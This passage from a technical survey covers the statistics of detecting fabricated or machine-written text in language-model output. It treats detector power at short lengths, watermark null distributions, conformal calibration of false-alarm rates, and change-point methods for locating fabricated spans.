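Tests of detectors for machine-written text show how these predictions fare on real scores. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, consider detectors that average a score over all tokens of a passage. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of a token's score in human text, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same for machine text. A passage then needs at least

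$$\frac{(a\,\sigma_0+b\,\sigma_1)^2}{\rho\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}$$

tokens. Here $a$ sets the false-positive rate per passage (1.645 for 5%), $b$ sets the power (0.842 for 80%), and $\rho$ is the number of effectively independent scores per token. The required length grows with the inverse square of the separation $\mu_1-\mu_0$, so a detector with half the separation needs four times as much text. In one of their simulations, with a separation of 0.25 standard deviations and $\rho=0.54$, the formula gives 298 tokens for 80% power at a 1% false-positive rate. The shortest length they tried that reached this power was 300.

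They then tested three detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, and on passages that two open models wrote on the same topics. Two of the detectors use the probability or rank that the small model GPT-2 gives each token, and the third, Binoculars, compares two larger models. Janga and Zhan cut every passage to a fixed length and set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate per passage. The table gives the share of machine-written passages that each detector flagged.

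| Tokens in passage | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At ten tokens, two of the three detectors flagged machine text no more often than their target false-positive rate for human text. Power declined gradually as texts got shorter, rather than falling steeply below some length as Janga and Zhan had expected. The jump between 100 and 200 tokens may partly reflect a change in the mix of texts, because few news articles were long enough for the 200-token test. At that length, Binoculars caught 85% of machine-written reviews but only 34% of machine-written encyclopedia passages.

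The inverse-square rule holds only if the separation per token is the same at every length, and here it wasn't. Janga and Zhan estimate, by extrapolating from the log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens, that 80% power would require about 1,100 tokens. The same calculation from the scores at ten tokens gives about 6,000. The difference in mean score between human and machine text was 0.46 at 200 tokens but only 0.13 at ten, and the scores of short passages also varied much more. This is probably because a model predicts the opening words of a passage poorly when it has no earlier text.

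These detectors are also much weaker than fabrication probes. For Binoculars, 10.5% power at ten tokens corresponds to a shift of only about 0.12 standard deviations per token, compared with 1.8 in the running example. A fabricated span in the middle of an answer should avoid the problem with opening words, because plenty of text comes before it. But its position is unknown, whereas Janga and Zhan's detectors scored one passage with known ends. In the standard model, a known passage needs a standardized total of 2.49, while a ten-token segment hidden among 2,000 tokens needs 4.76. The required length grows with the square of that total, so for the same shift per token, a segment must be nearly four times as long to be found when its position is unknown.

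## Setting thresholds that keep the promised false-alarm rate

The thresholds used so far, such as 4.9 for the full scan, assume that clean scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Real scores meet neither assumption, so these thresholds can be badly wrong. Suppose neighbouring clean scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional token of distance. The total of ten scores then has a standard deviation 61% larger than it would if the scores were independent, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean 2,000-token answers with a ten-token window flags most of them.

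Clean scores also vary with topic and position. If a detector's scores average 0.3 higher on legal questions for reasons unrelated to fabrication, the standardized total of every 100-token window in a legal answer rises by 3. Detectors that use token probabilities may react to the opening of an answer, as Janga and Zhan's seemed to.

### Natural text against a calculated null distribution

Watermarks show how far a calculated null distribution can be from the real one. *TANGO* uses a secret key to divide all tokens into three colour classes of nearly equal size. Its detector counts how often a token's colour and the colour of the token two places earlier satisfy a fixed rule, which should happen a third of the time in unmarked text. With $C$ matches among $T$ pairs, the score is

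$$z=\frac{C-T/3}{\sqrt{2T/9}} .$$

If the colours are evenly spread and the matches are independent, $z$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 4 in about 0.003% of unmarked texts.

Natural text scored slightly too low on the model LLaDA, as described earlier, but too high on the model Dream, where the mean was 1.07 and three of 300 texts (1%) exceeded 4. That is roughly 300 times the predicted rate, although with so few texts the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Random tokens scored as predicted on both models, so the formula is correct and the problem lies in its assumptions about natural text.

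*TANGO* traces the problem to two causes. First, the three colour classes contain equal numbers of tokens, but natural text uses some tokens more often than others. For LLaDA, the classes made up 32%, 29% and 39% of the text. Second, nearby tokens tend to have related colours. When the detector compared adjacent tokens, the three possible versions of the rule held 30.2%, 36.6% and 33.2% of the time. Unequal class frequencies alone would give 32.9%, 33.8% and 33.3%, so most of the error comes from dependence between neighbours. Comparing tokens two places apart reduces it but does not remove it.

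This kind of error grows with length, because a match rate that stays slightly too high raises the mean of $z$ in proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. On texts four times as long, Dream's mean would be about 2.1, and about 4.5% of unmarked texts would exceed 4 if the spread stayed the same. *TANGO* therefore recommends setting the threshold for each new model on that model's own unmarked text. Fabrication detectors also need their thresholds set separately for each model.

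### Ranking an output among clean ones

The simplest remedy avoids formulas for the null distribution altogether. Collect $m$ clean outputs from the same model, on similar topics and of similar length. These form the calibration set. Run the complete scan on each of them and keep its highest total, $M_i$. Then run the same scan on the new output to get $M$, and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: M_i\ge M\}}{m+1}.$$

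This is a conformal p-value, which *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies in detail. It requires a clean new output to be exchangeable with the calibration outputs, meaning that swapping them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The clean output's total is then equally likely to take any rank among all $m+1$ totals. This holds even if the scores are spiky and autocorrelated and the scan searches two million overlapping windows, because these conditions affect all clean outputs in the same way.

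Suppose there are $m=199$ clean outputs and the new output's highest total is 5.3. If three clean outputs scored at least as high, the p-value is $4/200=0.02$. If none did, it is $1/200=0.005$, the lowest value possible with 199 clean outputs, however high the new total is. For a false-positive rate of 1% per output, the rule is to flag the new output when at most one clean output scored at least as high. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 clean outputs, because with 199 the p-value is never low enough to flag anything.

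The highest total rises with length even on clean text, so thresholds need to be matched on length, but matching divides the clean outputs into smaller groups. RAGTruth's test set has 1,757 clean answers, enough for eight length groups of about 220 if they divided evenly. Long clean outputs are also rare. If errors occurred independently at the rate found in RAGTruth's short answers, only about one 2,000-token answer in 1,300 would be clean. Newer models probably do better, but people would still have to check each long answer in full.

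### An average over calibration sets

The exact guarantee is that, for a clean new output exchangeable with the calibration outputs,

$$\Pr(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha ,$$

where the probability covers both the random choice of calibration set and the random new output. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for such tests, stresses that this is an average over both. The paper also notes that the guarantee requires nothing of the detector's accuracy. A useless detector gives valid p-values that catch almost nothing.

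Someone who deploys a detector has only one calibration set, and it may be an unlucky one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false-positive rate across calibration sets. For scores without ties it is

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\;m+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor (m+1)\alpha\rfloor .$$

With 199 clean outputs and $\alpha=0.01$, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(2, 198) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is exactly 1%, but 41% of them give a higher rate. The table shows the spread for a 1% target.

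| Clean outputs | Lowest possible p-value | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 2% | Rate exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 14% | 3.0% |
| 199 | 0.005 | 9% | 2.4% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | practically zero | 1.2% |

Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values upwards so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every threshold for the particular calibration set in use. With 1,000 clean outputs and 90% confidence, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. A single threshold is easier to guarantee. With 230 clean outputs, flagging only new outputs that score above all of them gives 90% confidence that the actual false-alarm rate is at most 1%, since $0.99^{230}\approx0.10$.

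A watermark's average false-positive rate over keys can also differ from the rate for the one key a provider uses. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a provider that draws one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%. The paper recommends a stricter threshold on the p-value. If the average rate over keys is at most 0.1%, no more than a tenth of keys can have a rate above 1%.

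### Shuffling tokens and resampling blocks

When clean outputs are scarce, reference texts can be made by shuffling the suspicious output's own token scores, but the resulting threshold is too low if neighbouring scores are correlated. This method runs the scan on 199 shuffled copies and ranks the original total among the results. Shuffling preserves every score, including the spikes, so it doesn't assume a bell curve. But it destroys autocorrelation, which makes high totals common in clean text. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the threshold for the highest ten-token total must be about 6.8 to limit false alarms to 1%, but shuffled scores would give about 4.3. Mallappa's shuffled solutions showed the same effect on real text.

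Block resampling cuts the scores into blocks of consecutive tokens and joins the blocks in random order. This preserves dependence within each block but breaks it at the joins. If blocks are $b$ tokens long, two scores $k$ tokens apart fall in the same block with probability $1-k/b$, so their correlation drops from $\rho_k$ to about $(1-k/b)\rho_k$. The next table applies this to a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring scores, the value for Itkin's recurrent detector.

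| Order of the scores | Standard deviation of a ten-token total |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.1 |
| Random order of 50-token blocks | 8.8 |
| Random order of 10-token blocks | 7.6 |
| Random order of single tokens | 3.2 |

Longer blocks reproduce the noise better, but they also tend to keep a fabricated span intact. A ten-token span stays whole inside a 50-token block 82% of the time. The resampled text then contains the same high total as the original, so the original doesn't stand out. The blocks should therefore come from clean outputs. Long clean answers are scarce, but forty 50-token blocks from shorter answers make a 2,000-token reference text.

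Such a text is only an approximation, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. Blocks of 50 tokens lose the slow drifts that Mallappa found over thousands of tokens. Mixing blocks from many answers also averages out differences between topics, so the threshold will be too low for topics where clean scores are high. Resampling can generate any number of reference texts and p-values as small as desired, but it adds no information about how high clean scores can go, because thousands of texts built from 20 clean answers contain only the extremes in those 20. Checking the resulting threshold on whole clean outputs is worthwhile, even if there are only a few.

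### DenMark's calibrated search

*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete example of calibrating a search over several scales. Its watermark puts the signal in the meaning of 25-token units. Paraphrasing can lengthen or shorten these units, so the detector tries all 26 unit sizes from 12 to 37 tokens. For each size, it cuts the text into consecutive units, scores each unit with the secret key, and averages the scores over the whole text.

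The calibration texts are news passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Ma and colleagues sort them by length into bins 25 tokens wide, with 10,000 passages in each. The detector compares a new text only with passages in its own bin, and calculates a separate p-value $p_s$ for each unit size $s$ using the ranking formula above. It then applies a Bonferroni correction for the 26 sizes:

$$p_{\text{scan}}=\min\{1,\;26\min_s p_s\}.$$

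If an unmarked text is exchangeable with the calibration texts in its length bin, the probability that $p_{\text{scan}}\le\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This bound holds however the scores for different sizes depend on each other.

The correction requires many calibration passages. To flag anything at a 1% rate, the detector needs a p-value below $0.01/26\approx0.00038$ for at least one unit size, so at most two of the 10,000 calibration passages can score as high. With 199 passages, the lowest possible corrected p-value would be $26/200=0.13$, so the detector could not flag anything even at a 10% rate.

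Ma and colleagues tested the procedure with 100 keys on 10,000 further passages from sources not used for calibration. At a nominal 1%, the average false-positive rate was 0.61% with one model's tokens and 0.63% with the other's, and no key exceeded 0.98%. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because allowing two higher passages out of 10,000 gives a limit of 0.78% instead of 1%. The rest arises because a text that scores high at 25 tokens often does so at 26 as well, but the Bonferroni correction counts these as separate chances of a false alarm.

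A Bonferroni correction is impractical for a full scan of a 2,000-token output, because a 1% false-alarm rate across two million windows would require about 200 million clean outputs. Ranking the result of the whole search avoids this problem, and Ma and colleagues did this when they added a search over starting positions. Their search covered 286 combinations of size and position, so a Bonferroni correction with 10,000 passages could not have produced a p-value below 2.9%. With the search calibrated as a whole, the detector found at least 98% of marked texts after an attacker had inserted 25 unrelated tokens at the start, compared with under 4% when it used a single fixed size and starting position.

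Adjusting the totals separately for each window length is still useful before the final ranking. When neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standardized total has a standard deviation of 1.0 for a single token, 1.6 for ten tokens and 1.7 for a hundred. Ranking the maximum of the unadjusted totals keeps the promised false-alarm rate, but longer windows raise the threshold and make single-token errors harder to detect. The adjustment can use the mean and standard deviation for each length from one set of clean outputs, with a second set used to calibrate the maximum of the adjusted totals.

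### New topics and new models

The false-alarm guarantee holds only when the calibration and test data are exchangeable. Ma and colleagues drew both sets of passages from the same news collection, so their results show that the procedure works when this condition is met, but not whether it works when the data change. Dao and colleagues tested such changes for SynthID, Google's text watermark, whose detector relies on a threshold set from unmarked text. Thresholds from C4 failed on Python code for every key tested. Calibration also failed on later versions of the same dataset, which is worrying because an operator would probably overlook that kind of change. Across the text and image watermarks in the study, the worst actual false-alarm rates exceeded 40% when the advertised rate was 1%.

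Fabrication detectors are unlikely to be more stable, since their scores depend on a model's activations or probabilities as well as on the text, and a new version of the model changes both. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises a related concern about detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A threshold that works on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false-positive rate on real users' messages. The paper calls a threshold's ability to keep the same false-positive rate across different kinds of harmless text "calibration transfer".

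*ConformalGuard* (2026) sets thresholds for classifiers of phishing email and bounds the false-positive rate when clean data shifts. If the clean distributions at calibration and in use differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, the rate is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the promised rate. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound is often loose. Suppose the highest totals of clean outputs follow a bell curve that moves up by half a standard deviation on a new topic. Then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.20, and the bound for a 1% threshold is 21%. The threshold would actually flag 3.4% of clean outputs, which is still more than three times the promised rate. *ConformalGuard* also notes that monitoring can warn of a shift but does not restore the guarantee.

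A partial remedy is to keep a separate calibration set for each main topic and use the largest of the resulting p-values. This controls the false-positive rate as long as a clean new output is exchangeable with at least one of the sets, even if nobody knows which. It also lowers power, because the test flags an output only if it looks unusual for every topic. The guarantee does not extend to topics that none of the sets covers.

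*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combined four uncertainty scores through conformal p-values to identify prompts likely to produce fabrications. It adjusted the threshold until the measured false-positive rate per prompt met a 10% target. At that rate, the method caught 57% to 71% of such prompts on one question set and 82% to 91% on another, depending on the model. Enlarging the calibration set from 1,000 to 3,000 prompts by pooling both question sets raised power slightly in most cases. These results show that mixed calibration data can still rank prompts well, but not that an unadjusted threshold would have kept the false-positive rate at 10% despite the shift.

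### Mislabelled outputs and reused data

Checking that an output is clean is difficult, so some calibration outputs will contain fabrications that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that this usually makes a test too cautious. Hidden bad outputs tend to score high, which raises the threshold. Suppose ten of 199 calibration outputs contain an unnoticed invented citation and all ten outscore the clean ones. To be flagged at the 1% level, a new output with the same kind of citation must rank in the top two when grouped with those ten, so the power is only 2/11, or 18%. Contamination of 5% is quite plausible, given that the labelling procedure of Obeso and colleagues missed about a fifth of planted errors.

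If the hidden bad outputs score low instead, false alarms increase, but in this example only from 1% to 1.05%. Discarding the highest-scoring calibration outputs on the assumption that they must be bad is a much worse mistake. If all 199 were clean and someone removed the top ten, the threshold would fall to the original eleventh-highest score, and the false-positive rate would average 5.5%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people re-examine the highest-scoring outputs, perhaps 50 of them, and removing only those confirmed as bad. This focuses the limited time for checking on the outputs where mislabelling does the most harm.

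The definition of "clean" can be loose. Li and colleagues count a prompt as clean if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers share enough wording with a reference answer, so up to two answers can be wrong. They acknowledge that word overlap also misjudges correct answers that are phrased differently. A threshold set on such data controls the false-positive rate under their definition of clean, which may not match what a user considers a sound answer.

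Reusing the calibration data also breaks the guarantee. A detector trained on the calibration outputs will tend to give them lower scores than new clean ones, which makes the threshold too low. Choosing a window length, a layer of the model or a pooling rule on those outputs has a similar but milder effect. If someone tries 20 unrelated detectors on the same 199 clean outputs and keeps the one whose threshold happens to be most lenient, a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% will typically become an actual rate of about 2.6%. Kramár and colleagues run this risk because they choose both probes and thresholds on one validation set. Tuning on one set of clean outputs and calibrating on another avoids the problem, provided nobody changes the detector after seeing the second set's results.

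### A calibrated token probability is a different promise

Some detectors give each token a probability of being fabricated. These probabilities are calibrated if, for instance, 90% of the tokens given a probability of 0.9 are fabricated. Calibration alone does not control false alarms, because we can infer little from it about how many clean outputs will be flagged.

Equally well-calibrated token probabilities can produce very different false-alarm rates per answer. For example, a detector might score 100 answers of 2,000 tokens each, half of them clean and half containing a ten-token fabrication. It gives a probability of 0.9 to 500 tokens, of which 450 are fabricated, and 0.00025 to the other 199,500, of which 50 are fabricated, so both probabilities are calibrated. If each of the 50 clean answers contains one of the 50 sound tokens scored at 0.9, every clean answer is flagged. If all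 50 tokens fall in one clean answer, only 2% of clean answers are flagged.

The two promises also fail under different conditions. Suppose a newer model fabricates half as often, but the detector scores its sound text the same way as before. The detector then assigns a probability of 0.9 to about 225 fabricated tokens and 50 sound ones. Only 82% of these tokens are fabricated, so the probabilities are too high. The false-positive rate per clean output stays the same, because it depends only on how clean outputs score.

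## Change-point methods for finding where a bad passage starts and ends

A calibrated scan can show that an answer contains a suspicious passage. Correcting the answer also requires knowing where that passage begins and ends. Change-point methods estimate these boundaries by searching for positions where the distribution of the scores changes.

### Lasting and temporary changes

In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, one wrong step can spoil everything after it, so the scores may rise once and stay high until the end. In the invented citation, by contrast, the text goes bad at token 1,204 and is sound again from token 1,214. Statisticians call a temporary change like this an epidemic change, because early work on it dealt with outbreaks of disease.

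The usual test for a lasting change splits the text after token $k$ and compares the mean scores on the two sides:

$$C(k)=\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\;\bigl|\bar x_{1:k}-\bar x_{k+1:n}\bigr| .$$

The square root puts all splits on the same scale. If the example answer went wrong at token 1,204 and stayed wrong, the expected contrast at that split would be 39, and a shift of just 0.25 per token would give 5.5. For the ten-token citation, the best split gives only 0.5, because 787 sound tokens fall on the same side of the split as the citation. A test for an epidemic change compares the citation with all the other tokens, which gives 5.7.

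Itkin models the start of a fabrication as a single change, arguing that starts are rare and that a span tends to continue once it begins. This is reasonable for a monitor that only has to catch the first start, but it suits a finished answer less well because the answer may contain several spans. RAGTruth has about 0.75 fabricated spans per answer. If 35% of answers contain at least one, as in its test set, an affected answer averages about two.

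### Three searches on one sequence

Take 16 tokens whose scores are high from token 7 to token 10:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

To keep the comparison simple, let every method use a threshold of 3.

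Binary segmentation, which dates from 1981, calculates $C(k)$ for every split and takes the largest. If that exceeds the threshold, the method cuts the sequence there and repeats the search on both pieces. Otherwise it stops. Here the largest contrast is 2.17, after token 6 and again after token 10, which is below the threshold, so the method stops without finding a change. These are the true boundaries, but a split at either one averages the four high scores with six ordinary ones, which lowers the contrast. A split after token 8 has a contrast of zero because it puts half of the high scores on each side.

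Circular binary segmentation looks for both ends at once. Olshen and colleagues (2004), in *Circular binary segmentation for the analysis of array-based DNA copy number data*, developed it to find stretches of the genome that a cancer cell has gained or lost. The method joins the two ends of the sequence into a circle and cuts the circle at two places. For a segment of $w$ tokens, the contrast is

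$$\sqrt{\frac{w(n-w)}{n}}\;\bigl|\bar x_{\text{inside}}-\bar x_{\text{outside}}\bigr| .$$

Sixteen tokens allow 120 pairs of cuts. The best pair encloses tokens 7 to 10, with a contrast of 4.85. The method marks that segment and searches again inside each of the three resulting pieces. Every contrast there is below 1, so it stops with the right answer.

The first round of this search is essentially the scan that compares each window with the rest of the text, so a 2,000-token answer again requires about two million comparisons. The original method also judges significance by shuffling the scores, as *A Faster Circular Binary Segmentation Algorithm* (Venkatraman and Olshen, 2006) describes. With autocorrelated fabrication scores, shuffling would set the threshold too low, as the last section explains. *Simple binary segmentation frameworks for identifying variation in DNA copy number* (Yang,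 2012) replaces the shuffling with the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty for each extra parameter. This requires less computation, but a standard penalty also assumes independent scores.

Seeded binary segmentation keeps the simple one-split test and applies it to many shorter intervals. Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Seeded Binary Segmentation*, fix these intervals in advance, which keeps the cost nearly proportional to the length of the sequence however many changes it contains. In the simplest version, each layer of intervals is half as long as the one before, and neighbouring intervals overlap by half. Sixteen tokens give one interval of 16 tokens, three of 8, seven of 4 and fifteen of 2. Eight of these intervals have a contrast above 2:

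| Interval | Best split | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–16 | after 6 or 10 | 2.17 |
| Tokens 1–8 | after 6 | 3.43 |
| Tokens 5–12 | after 10 | 2.29 |
| Tokens 9–16 | after 10 | 3.43 |
| Tokens 5–8 | after 6 | 2.65 |
| Tokens 9–12 | after 10 | 2.75 |
| Tokens 6–7 | after 6 | 2.12 |
| Tokens 10–11 | after 10 | 2.40 |

Two intervals exceed 3, and each contains only one end of the high run. Together they locate both ends.

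When many intervals exceed the threshold, the method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Changepoint Detection in Complex Models* (2024) describes one option, which is to accept the strongest split first. The narrowest-over-threshold rule instead accepts the split from the shortest interval, discards every interval that contains that split, and repeats. A short interval is less likely to contain two changes that cancel or blur each other. With a threshold of 2, all eight intervals in the table would qualify. The narrowest-over-threshold rule would start with the pair of tokens 6 and 7, then take the pair 10 and 11, after which no intervals would remain.

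Finding each end separately makes detection harder, because neither test uses all the evidence. The seeded contrasts are 3.43, compared with 4.85 for the circular search. In the 2,000-token answer, the same kind of grid gives an expected contrast of 3.9 for the citation's start and 4.7 for its end, compared with 5.7 for the circular search. At a threshold near the full scan's 4.9, the seeded search would usually miss the start. A denser grid would recover some of the lost contrast.

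### How precisely the scores fix a boundary

Even after a search has found the right neighbourhood, noise can move the estimated boundary. Suppose the shift $\mu$ is known and the scores are independent. Starting the segment $j$ tokens late leaves out $j$ fabricated tokens, which lowers the log-likelihood by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j}\left(\mu x_i-\frac{\mu^2}{2}\right).$$

This sum has mean $j\mu^2/2$ and standard deviation $\mu\sqrt j$. The late start looks better than the true one when the sum is negative, which happens with probability $\Phi(-\mu\sqrt j/2)$. The same formula applies to a start that is $j$ tokens early.

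| Shift per token | Offset needed before it beats the true boundary less than 5% of the time | Chance that the best boundary is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4 tokens | 58% |
| 1.0 | 11 tokens | 28% |
| 0.5 | 44 tokens | 9% |

The uncertainty in the boundary's location grows with $1/\mu^2$, so halving the shift quadruples the uncertainty. A longer text doesn't help, because tokens far from the boundary carry no information about its location. Even with the example's good detector, the estimates of both ends of the invented citation would be exactly right only about a third of the time.

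Uneven scores make one end of a span harder to locate than the other. The probe in *External Observers May See More Clearly* has a shift of 1.8 at the first fabricated token but only about 0.8 afterwards. At the end of a span, an offset would have to reach about 17 tokens to meet the table's 5% standard, and most fabricated spans are shorter than that.

Because of this uncertainty, it may be better to report an interval than a single position. *Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (Fryzlewicz, 2020) finds the shortest intervals that each contain a change, at a chosen confidence level for all of them together. To test an interval, the method subtracts a constant from its scores and takes the largest standardized sum, in absolute value, over any run of scores inside it. If this sum exceeds a threshold for every possible constant, the method treats the interval as containing a change. The threshold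 is set so that the probability of pure noise exceeding it anywhere in the sequence is $\alpha$. In an interval without a change, some constant leaves only noise, so the probability of reporting any such interval is at most $\alpha$.

This guarantee holds even if the method misses some changes, and it doesn't require knowing how many there are. SMUCE, an earlier method that Fryzlewicz discusses, instead first estimates the number of changes and then gives a confidence set for signals with that many changes.

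The intervals can be long. At 90% confidence, the threshold for a 2,000-token answer is about 4.5. By a rough calculation, the shortest interval that would typically qualify contains the invented citation and about 140 sound tokens on one side of it, which narrows the search to a paragraph. The calculation again assumes independent, normally distributed scores. *Robust Narrowest Significance Pursuit* (2021) tests for changes in the median instead, which should suit detectors whose scores have isolated spikes.

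### Locating watermarked segments

Researchers have tested these methods most thoroughly on watermarked text, where the true boundaries are known. In *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, Li, Li and Zhang (2024) were among the first to treat finding the watermarked passages as a change-point problem. They take a window of about 20 tokens around each token and measure how well it matches the secret key. They then compute a p-value by ranking that match among the matches with randomly drawn keys. The p-values are roughly uniform in unmarked text and close to zero in marked text.

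A shift in the mean isn't the only thing that could distinguish the two, so they compare whole distributions. If $F_{a:b}(t)$ is the share of p-values from token $a$ to token $b$ that are at most $t$, the contrast for a split after token $k$ of $m$ is

$$\frac{k(m-k)}{m^{3/2}}\;\max_t\bigl|F_{1:k}(t)-F_{k+1:m}(t)\bigr| .$$

They apply it to seeded intervals of at least 50 tokens, judge the best split in each interval by resampling blocks of 20 p-values, and select splits by the narrowest-over-threshold rule. Resampling in blocks is necessary because neighbouring windows overlap, which makes their p-values dependent.

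Their tests used 500-token texts from three models, with 100 prompts for each setting. In one setting, 250 watermarked tokens preceded 250 unmarked ones. In another, 100 unmarked tokens replaced tokens 201 to 300. A third had four changes, 100 tokens apart, and the method did worse there than with one or two changes. Its accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of watermark. The kind that Blanchet and colleagues analyse gave the best results. With a different kind, the method sometimes reported changes in texts that were watermarked throughout, including one near token 157, where the watermark was too weak to detect.

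*Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* improves the p-values instead of the search. A watermark can barely influence a token that the model was almost certain to write, so these tokens add mostly noise. For the better-performing watermark, the likelihood ratio gives a token with probability $p$ a weight of $(1-p)/p$, which is 9 when $p=0.1$ and 0.11 when $p=0.9$. Calculating $p$ normally requires the user's prompt, which a detector rarely has. The method works through the text in small pieces and uses the preceding tokens as the prompt, so the missing user prompt affects only the beginning. On texts from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it located changes more accurately than the baselines.

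Both methods treat the two ends of a marked segment as separate changes. WISER, the method in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, uses the epidemic model. For a single segment, it chooses the start $s$ and end $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i\notin[s,t]}\left(x_i-\mu_0-b\right),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean score of unmarked text and $b$ is a small positive offset. Leaving a marked token outside the segment raises this sum on average, and so does taking an unmarked token into it. Since the total over the whole text is fixed, the best segment is also the one with the highest total of $x_i-\mu_0-b$ inside it, as in Karlin and Altschul's method. In the 16-token sequence, an offset of 0.7 selects tokens 7 to 10 in one pass.

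WISER requires the mean score at every marked token to exceed $\mu_0$ by at least some minimum $d$, but the increase can vary from token to token. Under its assumptions, the error should be of order $1/d$ tokens, or $1/d^2$ under a stricter condition on the noise, regardless of text length. The bound that Li, Li and Zhang prove for their method grows roughly with the square root of the length. For 500 tokens and 20-token windows, it is on the order of 180 tokens, so it gives little idea of the method's practical accuracy.

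To handle several segments, WISER adds the block screening described earlier, with blocks of about $\sqrt n$ tokens. It discards isolated groups of high-scoring blocks as probable false alarms, widens the remaining groups, and then searches for the exact endpoints. The total computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

The WISER paper compares its method with earlier ones on 2,500-token continuations of 200 news articles. Each text had five marked segments of increasing length. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. Overlap is intersection over union, and the Rand index is the share of token pairs for which the estimated and true segmentations agree on whether both tokens are in the same segment.

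| Method | Overlap | Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| WISER | 0.971 | 0.997 |
| Aligator | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| WaterSeeker | 0.469 | 0.854 |
| Seeded intervals with narrowest-over-threshold | 0.450 | 0.981 |
| Search given the true number of segments | 0.977 | 0.998 |

Across six models, WISER's overlap was 0.94 to 0.97, while the seeded method's was 0.38 to 0.46. WISER was also the fastest method in a separate timing test. Aligator's overlap was fairly high on this model, but its precision was only 0.54, which suggests it reported many spurious segments.

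The Rand index, which Li, Li and Zhang used as their main measure, can be misleading, as the seeded method's two scores show. For the invented citation, a method that found the start but missed the end would score 0.996, even though it would put the 787 sound tokens that follow in the same segment as the citation.

These tests used much longer segments than fabrication detectors have to find. Li, Li and Zhang's segments had at least 100 tokens, and a test of WISER with especially closely spaced segments used 60-token segments with gaps of 30 tokens. Fabricated spans in RAGTruth have a median length of 5 words. A ten-token span can fill only half of a 20-token window, so the windowed p-values would always understate its signal. In the 2,000-token example, WISER's blocks would have about 45 tokens. At a 5% false-positive rate per answer, the block with the citation would pass the first screening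 about a third of the time, and the next step might still discard it. WISER's estimator for a single segment has no such limit, so it may be more useful for fabrications than the full method.

Dependence between scores is another obstacle. WISER remained accurate in most simulations where the model's token probabilities were correlated over time. But the scores of unmarked tokens stayed independent in those simulations, as watermark theory predicts, so the results provide no evidence about how WISER would perform on autocorrelated fabrication scores.

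### The first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Reasoning errors may look more like lasting changes, because later steps build on earlier ones. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for the first wrong step. They average the model's activations over each step, score each step, and report the first one whose score crosses a threshold. For training and evaluation, they count every step after the first error as wrong.

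This rule is less reliable when more sound steps come before the error. Suppose a sound step crosses the threshold 2% of the time, independently of the others, and the first wrong step crosses it 90% of the time. The rule then locates an error at step 5 correctly 83% of the time, but an error at step 30 only 50% of the time. The allowance for early false alarms in Alvarez and Baheri's theorem is also proportional to the number of steps before the error.

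They trained two detectors. One uses the correct labels of the solution it is judging, so it can only show how much information the activations contain. The other uses only the activations, which it processes in both directions after the model has finished writing. The table gives the share of first errors that the second detector and two simpler methods located.

| Test set | Usable detector | Token entropy | Linear probe |
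|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (mathematics) | 34.4% | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 92.9% | 43.8% | 68.8% |
| HaluEval (fabricated answers) | 78.6% | 42.3% | 68.7% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 96.8% | 68.5% | 89.3% |

On ProcessBench, the usable detector had a much higher AUROC over steps than entropy (0.750 compared with 0.571) but located fewer first errors. A detector's score can separate most wrong steps from sound ones and still cross the threshold too early or too late. Even the detector with access to the labels located only 68.7% of first errors there.

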